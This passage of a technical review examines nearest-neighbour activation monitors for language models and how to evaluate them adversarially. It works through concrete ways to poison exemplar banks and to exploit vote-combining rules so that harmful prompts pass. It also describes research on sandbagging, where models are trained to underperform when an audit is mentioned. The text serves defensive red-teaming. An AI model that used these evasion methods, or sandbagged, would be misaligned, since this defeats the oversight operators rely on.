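Operators want to learn from new attacks quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has updated from live traffic since April 2026. The guardrail, a small fine-tuned language model, adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. A nearest-neighbour monitor can adapt even faster, because the operator only has to add exemplars.

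If users' prompts enter the bank, outsiders can influence later votes. The riskiest design would automatically store a prompt as a safe example whenever it passed the monitor, because each successful attack would then make the next one easier. Detectors that learn from recent traffic have the same weakness even without a bank. Khilar found that every detector's catch rate fell sharply when a campaign grew slowly, because the detectors had come to treat it as normal.

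Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how many changed entries a plain vote can tolerate. Let *a* be the number of votes for the winning label and *b* the number for the other. With two labels and an odd *k*, the result stays the same as long as the attacker adds, removes or alters no more than

e = ⌈(a − b) / 2⌉ − 1

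entries, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The reason is that each changed entry can turn at most one vote from the winner to the loser.

An unweighted vote with *k* = 13, a threshold of one half and 11 harmful votes has a = 11 and b = 2, so e = ⌈4.5⌉ − 1 = 4. Each safe entry that an attacker inserts near the prompt pushes out the farthest of the 13 neighbours. If that neighbour is harmful every time, four insertions leave 7 harmful votes and 6 safe ones, and the monitor still flags the prompt. A fifth leaves 6 harmful votes and 7 safe ones, and the prompt passes. The attacker may need more than five insertions, because some of the neighbours pushed out may be safe.

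*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives a formula that leads to the same answer. The prompt has 11 harmful votes and needs 7 to stay flagged, so it can lose 4. The formula also works for other thresholds. With a threshold of 4, the prompt can lose 7 votes, but a harmless prompt with 2 harmful votes needs only 2 more to be flagged, instead of 5, so outsiders can cause false alarms more easily.

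The certificate is small because *k* is small. Even a unanimous vote among 13 neighbours tolerates only 6 changed entries. Jia and colleagues report results with 500 changed training images, but tolerating that many requires a vote among at least 1,001 neighbours, ten times the size of kNNGuard's whole bank.

It also doesn't cover votes weighted by inverse distance. Suppose 11 of the 13 neighbours are harmful and all 13 are 0.7 away, so each has a weight of 1.43. An attacker inserts one safe entry at a distance of 0.05, which has a weight of 20 and displaces one harmful neighbour. The ten remaining harmful votes make up 14.3 of the total weight of 37.1, so the risk score falls to 0.38 and the prompt passes. In kNNGuard, a new entry also changes the means and standard deviations used to standardise activations, which moves every other exemplar.

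A monitor that pools several layers needs a further correction, because one entry can vote at every layer. In SALLIE's text setting for Phi-3.5, a new entry could change up to 16 of the 80 votes. If all 80 votes were malicious, adding one entry would leave at least 64 malicious votes, but adding two could leave 48, which is below the roughly 52 needed for a flag. Two well-placed entries in a bank of 65,000 could therefore be enough to prevent a flag.

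The operator can reduce the risk by controlling who adds entries. If each account can contribute only one exemplar, overturning the 11-to-2 vote takes at least five accounts. Ming and colleagues add human review. Their system groups conversations that are unlike the training data, and a person examines a group only if it has at least 30 members. An outsider could send 30 similar conversations to trigger a review, but a security team decides what they mean. Language models then write new training examples, so the outsider's text doesn't go straight into the training set. A nearest-neighbour bank could follow the same procedure, though this would add some delay.

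### Combining two votes

A second signal helps most if the attacker has to evade both signals at once, which depends on how the monitor combines them. kNNGuard has an activation vote and an embedding vote. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.05 on the activation vote and 0.80 on the embedding vote, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Risk score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0.425 | Passes |
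| Let the more confident vote decide | 0.05 | Passes |
| Flag if either vote objects | 0.80 | Flagged |

The middle row shows kNNGuard's own rule. The activation score is 0.15 farther from one half than the embedding score is. This exceeds the margin of 0.1, so the monitor ignores the embedding vote, even though that vote strongly favoured a flag. Under this rule, an attacker who can push one score far enough towards safe doesn't need to change the other.

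Averaging over layers has a similar weakness, because safe votes at some layers can outweigh harmful ones at others. Applying the either-vote rule to layers would prevent this, but any of the nine layers could then cause a false alarm.

Confidence here means only that most neighbours share a label, and that label can be wrong for the input. On long prompts in Ronchetti's tests for harmful content, the complete monitor never ranked prompts better than the embedding vote alone. With the standard bank, its AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.785 for the embedding vote. But on the answer-checking task, adding the embedding vote to the two-bank version lowered the AUROC on long inputs from 0.607 to 0.515. An operator should therefore measure each vote separately on the relevant task and remove any that doesn't help.

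The either-vote rule can raise more false alarms than a single vote, but never more than the two votes' separate totals added together. Suppose each vote flags 1% of harmless prompts, or 100 out of 10,000. However the two votes are related, together they flag at most 200 prompts, or 2%. If they flag exactly the same prompts, the total stays at 1%.

To guarantee a total false-positive rate of at most 1%, the operator can set each vote's threshold to allow 0.5%. Each vote then catches fewer harmful prompts, sometimes far fewer, as MTK's steep drop in recall at strict thresholds showed. On fixed tests, the two votes together may still catch more than one vote alone. If each catches 70% of harmful prompts and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%. That figure doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who looks for prompts that both votes miss. Finding out how hard such prompts are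 to find requires a test against the combined monitor.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar prompts

The monitor could abstain when a prompt's activation is too far from the nearest exemplar in the bank. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can help against an attacker who can move an activation any distance, but only along a randomly chosen direction.

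A classifier that always assigns one of two labels is vulnerable to this attacker. In an enormous ball around the data, at least one label fills no more than half of the volume. From almost any example with that label, close to half of all directions, or more, eventually lead into the region with the other label.

With a distance limit, the attacker must get close to an exemplar with the wrong label. Suppose there is one such exemplar at distance 2, and the monitor abstains unless an exemplar is within distance 1. On a flat plane, one in six directions passes close enough. In 20 dimensions, fewer than one in a million do. More exemplars increase the chance, but usually not by enough to offset the extra dimensions.

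The argument depends on the attacker being limited to a random direction. Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker who can move an activation anywhere will always win. Someone writing prompts has a level of control between these extremes, because they can try many wordings and keep those that move the activation in a useful direction. Abstaining also doesn't stop harmful prompts that land close to safe exemplars.

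The operator still has to decide what to do with prompts on which the monitor abstains. Letting them through would give attackers an easy route, so the monitor has to block them or send them to a slower check, and either choice affects harmless users. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) shows that when there are two classes, abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening ordinary performance, however the operator chooses when to abstain.

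Long prompts tend to lie far from a bank of short exemplars, so a distance limit can reject them even when nothing is wrong with them. In Ronchetti's answer-checking test, a limit of 0.8 on the average distance to the 13 nearest exemplars would reject many long inputs. A separate bank of long exemplars should reduce the problem.

Ming and colleagues measure how far each training example is from its ten nearest neighbours and treat a new conversation as unfamiliar if it is farther away than 99% of the training examples. With a bank of 100 exemplars, this limit would be unreliable because it would depend on the one or two most isolated ones. With SALLIE's 65,000, about 650 exemplars would lie beyond it.

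Unfamiliarity can be a useful warning sign in static tests. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that recognised 96% of unseen jailbreaks as unfamiliar and then learned from them. But the jailbreaks came from ten existing methods, and their writers had no reason to make them look familiar to this guardrail.

### Checking the answer

Adding a check on the model's answer means the attacker must get both the prompt and the answer past the checks, and the answer must still contain the harmful information to be useful. Bailey and colleagues also found in their tests that monitors using the answer's activations were generally harder to fool.

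Adding a second signal isn't a complete solution either. Tucker, Kirk and Gleave report that checking both prompts and answers stopped every attack in a static test on requests for catastrophically harmful help, but that an attack adapted to the checks often succeeded.

Checking answers also takes more work. The model has to generate at least part of an answer before the monitor can judge it, and the operator must either delay the text or risk showing some of it before the monitor flags it. A nearest-neighbour monitor would need a bank of labelled answers as well as labelled prompts. Repeated checks add false alarms. If the monitor votes after every 256 tokens of a 2,000-token answer, it votes seven times, and a 1% false positive rate per vote could interrupt up to 7% of harmless answers.

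## What should an adaptive evaluation of such a monitor require?

Secret banks, query limits and second checks may all help, but an operator can only find out how much by having someone try to beat the protected monitor. Researchers learned mostly from work on image classifiers that such tests are easy to do badly, and the rules they drew up apply to nearest-neighbour monitors with a few changes.

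### Why the tests have to be adaptive

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide to testing defences because most proposed defences failed soon after publication, which they blame largely on the difficulty of security evaluations. Their main rule is that evaluators should work out which attack could defeat the particular defence and then carry it out, instead of relying on existing attacks.

Random testing can't replace a deliberate attack. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it much sooner.

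Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In 2020, researchers got around thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using three types of automated attacker and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A defence can therefore have a near-zero attack success rate on a static test and still fail against new attacks. The result isn't direct evidence about nearest-neighbour monitors, because none of the twelve defences takes a nearest-neighbour vote on activations.

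Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested one detector against several rounds of attack in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*. Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. They trained small models to fail maths problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit, and tried to detect this with a statistical check on the text of the answers. The check had an AUROC of 0.978 at first, 0.659 after one revision of the attack and 0.560 after two. Its overall verdict was still correct after the first revision, so an evaluation that stopped there would have passed it. These attackers could retrain the model, which someone who only writes prompts can't do, but each round of retraining took only minutes.

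Static tests can also make a protection look worse than it is. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model to put its operator's instructions ahead of a user's. Adding a second model to check the answers helped little on fixed test sets, but it considerably slowed an automated attacker that learned from its own results.

### Who the attacker is and what they know

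An evaluation should start with a written threat model of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. A testable claim would be "Someone who has read the published design and can submit 10,000 prompts will get harmful help past the monitor for at most 2% of their goals", whereas "The monitor resists adversarial prompts" is too vague to test. A team that skips this step will either report a success rate without describing the attacker or narrow its description of the attacker after an attack succeeds.

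Because protection depends so much on what the attacker knows, the evaluation needs separate arms, all with the same harmful goals:

| Arm | What the attacker has | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Known bank | The encoder, exemplars, *k* and threshold | How strong the monitor is if everything leaks |
| Surrogate bank | The design and encoder, but only a bank of their own making | How much hiding the exemplars helps |
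| Query access | Replies to submitted prompts | What a customer could achieve |

If attackers achieve 40 of 100 goals when they know the exemplar bank and 35 when they use a surrogate, hiding the bank gives little protection. If they achieve only 4 with the surrogate, secrecy provides most of the protection, and a leak would remove it. The people who build the surrogate should not have seen the real bank. For query access, if the product might ever return scores, evaluators should test attackers who see scores separately from attackers who see only the monitor's decisions.

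An attacker who knows the bank can simulate everything other attackers learn by querying the monitor, so attacks with a known bank should have the highest success rate. If they don't, they are too weak. If a report tests only attacks with a hidden bank, readers can't tell how much of the monitor's robustness depends on keeping the bank secret.

### What to attack and what counts as success

An adaptive evaluation should attack the complete decision rule that the operator will run, including the standardisation, layer weights, any second vote and the threshold. For example, attacking only one of kNNGuard's two votes wouldn't show whether the other vote would have caught the prompt or been ignored.

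Evaluators should still report each vote separately, as Ronchetti did. If a report gives an AUROC but no threshold, readers can't tell which prompts would have passed, and the evaluators probably haven't tested the rule the monitor will use.

An attempt should count as a success only if the monitor doesn't flag it and the model's answer is harmful. A report that gives the monitor's misses and the model's harmful answers, but not how often both happen on the same attempt, leaves the success rate uncertain, as in the test of MTK.

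Soopal and colleagues show that an attack can easily stop working without anyone noticing. They retrained their final attack eight times from different random starting points, and it failed once even though the training had looked normal. They also found that eight other sandbagging models underperformed with one system prompt but not with the one used in the detector tests. A low detector score in those tests wouldn't have been a miss, because there was no sandbagging to detect.

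Grading the answers is another source of error. Nasr and colleagues found automated graders unreliable and checked all their successful attacks by hand. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. An external audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. The rest were mostly partial or sanitised replies, or refusals phrased in ways the list missed. Counting all 135 as successful attacks would overstate an attacker's success about tenfold.

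### Whether the attack was good enough

A failed attack is evidence for the monitor only if the attack could have succeeded. As the 2019 re-evaluation of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors showed, a vote can look robust because an optimiser has no gradient to follow. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that would reveal this:

- Attacks that don't use gradients should rarely succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.
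- Random search shouldn't find successful attacks that the main attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't raise the success rate. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- A new attack should succeed against a defence that is known to be weak.

Evaluators can test an attack on a weakened copy of the monitor, made by copying its bank and relabelling some of the harmful exemplars as safe. If the attack can't get past this copy, its failure against the real monitor is very weak evidence that the monitor is robust.

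Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than the ordinary attack it was meant to improve on. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) wrote a protocol for testing defences that restrict what an AI agent can do, and tried it on one called Progent. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so 2.6% underestimates the risk. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive attack may have been weak.

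The same trial shows why evaluators should first run the attacks without the defence. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so that application could not show whether Progent stops attacks. Leaving it out changes the three averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%.

### Budgets and costs

Attackers should succeed more often with more attempts, more computing time or more freedom to rewrite, so a report should plot success rate against the attacker's budget instead of giving only one rate. If success falls as the budget grows, the attack has a fault. The evaluators haven't found the limit of the attack's success if the rate is still rising at the largest budget they tested.

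The number of attempts an attacker is allowed can greatly change the result. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, under adaptive prompt-injection attacks on coding agents. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

In image tests, an attack with no limit on changes should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image. For a safety monitor, the same expectation applies only to passing the nearest-neighbour vote. An attacker can always do that with some harmless question, but the share of attempts that also produce a harmful answer may level off far below 100%.

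Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. An operator also needs to know how much effort that takes. An evaluation should therefore report the number of queries, the computing time and the hours of human work behind each successful attack, along with how many queries the monitor flagged. An attack that takes 5,000 queries and triggers 50 flags is more worrying than one that takes 5,000 and triggers 2,000, because the second would probably get the account closed. If an evaluation reports a low success rate without these figures, the attackers may have stopped early.

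### Human testers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Automated attackers have probably improved since then, but a large group of people brings many different ideas, whereas one program may keep trying variations of the same one. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system.

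The study by Guo and colleagues is a useful model for organising such a test. They recruited 127 paid remote workers, each of whom attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task. The workers tried to make the model break an instruction from its operator, such as a ban on revealing a password, and a program could check whether they had succeeded.

The bounty for each combination was $30 per assigned worker, shared among the workers who succeeded. Most combinations had 17 workers and a bounty of $510. This made hard tasks worth the effort, since few others were likely to share the reward. It also gave workers a reason not to tell each other what worked. Sharing methods would have made individual attackers look more capable than they were.

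| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with an answer monitor | 268 | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The last two columns show that testers succeeded on only 0.2% of attempts, but by trying repeatedly they succeeded on one task in 14.

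Such a study also needs a large number of tasks, as the table shows. The monitor appears to have reduced success from 11.7% to 7.1%, or from 31 tasks to 19. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 9.5 percentage points, so even with more than 260 tasks per system, the monitor's benefit could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because each worker attempted several tasks.

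The workers' qualifications ranged from high-school diplomas to doctorates, so this wasn't a test against specialists. Outside experts found attacks on one version of Anthropic's system that paid testers had missed, which suggests that specialists matter. Evaluators should report the testers' experience, the information they had, their hours and their pay, because a brief mention of manual attacks usually means that little effort went into them.

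### Different prompts and different banks

An average score can depend mainly on the mix of prompts. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the models refused about 65% of harmful requests with superficial changes such as slang or misspellings, but only 5% of those wrapped in a persuasive argument. Doubling the number of misspelt requests would have raised the average without making any model safer. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each prompt source and length range, especially since length alone can undermine a nearest-neighbour vote.

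Test prompts also need to differ from those in the bank, or the monitor may score well only by recognising near-copies. Ronchetti removed any harmful-content test prompt that matched a bank prompt or shared its first 200 characters, and excluded any answer-checking example with the same passage or question as one in the bank. A report's results are probably too optimistic if it gives only one average, or if it takes the bank and the test from the same collection without checking for duplicates.

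Changing the exemplar bank changes the classifier. In kNNGuard, it does so even for prompts that are far from the new exemplars. After a change, evaluators should rerun the saved attacks and measure the false positive rate again. They should also give attackers a fixed amount of time to revise their prompts, because rerunning the saved attacks alone would be a static test.

An operator who updates the bank every day can't repeat the whole evaluation each time. It may be more practical to test the update procedure by using it to build several banks and attacking each one. If a report doesn't give the bank's version or date, readers can't tell whether the results still apply.

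### Comparisons at the same false positive rate

A monitor can pass a hard test and still add little to simpler protections. The evaluation should therefore compare it with a linear probe, a separate classifier model and the answering model's own refusals. A monitor can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall, so the comparison is fair only if all the methods flag the same share of harmless prompts.

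Mishra and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 with 38 activation monitors on 15 open models. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. Their test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones.

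The table gives the median share of harmful prompts caught. The first four methods learned from the same 4,000 examples. Latent Guard compares an activation with the average harmful and average safe activations, much like a nearest-neighbour monitor with one averaged exemplar per label.

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Classifier using word frequencies | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 24.1% |
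| Linear probe, last token of the request | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier using sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |

Latent Guard did better when it used the last token before the reply, catching 44% after training on only 200 examples. But Mishra and colleagues found that its scores at that token closely tracked whether the model would refuse. At the median, it caught 94% of the harmful prompts the model refused and 18% of those it answered. Flagging a prompt the model already refuses adds no protection, so only the 18% could be useful. Even that figure overstates the benefit, because most of the audited "answers" contained no harmful help.

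This matters for nearest-neighbour monitors because most also use a final token. Evaluators should report how many of the flagged harmful prompts the model would have answered harmfully, and count the whole system's false alarms, including harmless prompts that the model itself refuses.

None of the 38 monitors uses a nearest-neighbour vote, and Mishra and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade them. Each threshold also depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts. The study is therefore more useful for deciding how to compare monitors than for predicting how a nearest-neighbour monitor would rank.

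The result also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. With the threshold set on harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the refusals did, but it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wrappers. With the threshold set on harmless prompts in such wrappers, the probe caught 8 points fewer harmful prompts than the refusals did. An operator should set the threshold on prompts that resemble real traffic and include difficult cases. Ordinary test prompts are little help in choosing between monitors, since all the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of prompt.

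In the adaptive part of the evaluation, each baseline needs an attack designed for it, with the same budget. Otherwise, the monitor that received the least attention from attackers may appear strongest.

### What the numbers can show

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1%. At a success rate of *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p = 0.00994. In general, the bound after *n* attempts with no successes is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts.

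The attempts are rarely independent. If testers make ten similar revisions for each of 30 goals, and the ten always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound is 9.5%. Repeating a test on the same prompts doesn't solve this. Narisetty and colleagues ran their test three times with very similar results, but each run used the same eight user tasks from each application, so the agreement is little evidence about other tasks. The bound also covers only attempts like those in the test, and someone may later invent a better attack.

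A high catch rate offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63.0%, probably because some targets were much harder than others. An attacker who learns from each reply could instead do better than the independent calculation predicts, so evaluators should measure success after many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

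Averages over attacks can also mislead. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 goals, the average is 30%, but an attacker who tries both could achieve from 30 to 60 goals. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an example as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

The evaluation should also measure false alarms carefully. A false positive rate of 1% on a million harmless prompts means 10,000 alarms, which would take a person about 333 hours to review at two minutes each. Measuring a much lower rate takes a large sample. Five alarms in 10,000 harmless prompts give an estimate of 0.05%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.12%.

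### A one-page reporting template

Evaluators should complete the first four rows before the attacks begin. Narisetty and colleagues also stated in advance what success and failure would mean for the defences they planned to test, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Encoder, layers, token positions, distance measure, *k*, vote weights, other signals and threshold |
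| Bank | Version, date, sources, number of exemplars per label and check for overlap with the test prompts |
| Threat model | The attacker's goals, knowledge and limits |
| Pass mark | The highest acceptable success rate in each arm, and what the operator will do if attackers exceed it |
| Harmless prompts | Sources, number, false positive rate with its 95% interval, and expected alarms per million |
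| Static test | Recall at that false positive rate, by source and prompt length |
| Known-bank attack | Goals attempted, goals achieved with a harmful and unflagged answer, and 95% interval |
| Surrogate-bank attack | The same figures, and how the testers built their banks |
| Query-only attack | The same figures, separately for scores and decisions |
| Budget | Success after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, with queries, flags, computing time and working hours |
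| Checks on the attack | Results against a weakened bank, without gradients, with random search and with twice the effort |
| Human testers | Number, experience, information, hours and pay |
| Grading | Definition of a harmful answer, method of grading and share checked by hand |
| Baselines | Results for a linear probe, a classifier model and the model's refusals, at the same false positive rate and attack budget |
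| Weakest results | The source, prompt length and attack with the most successes |
| Retest | Changes to the bank, encoder or threshold that require a new test, and the date of the next one |

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence could satisfy every item on their checklist and still be completely ineffective, so completing such a checklist doesn't prove that a monitor is safe. They also recommend publishing the code and the model. When researchers re-evaluated a group of defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.
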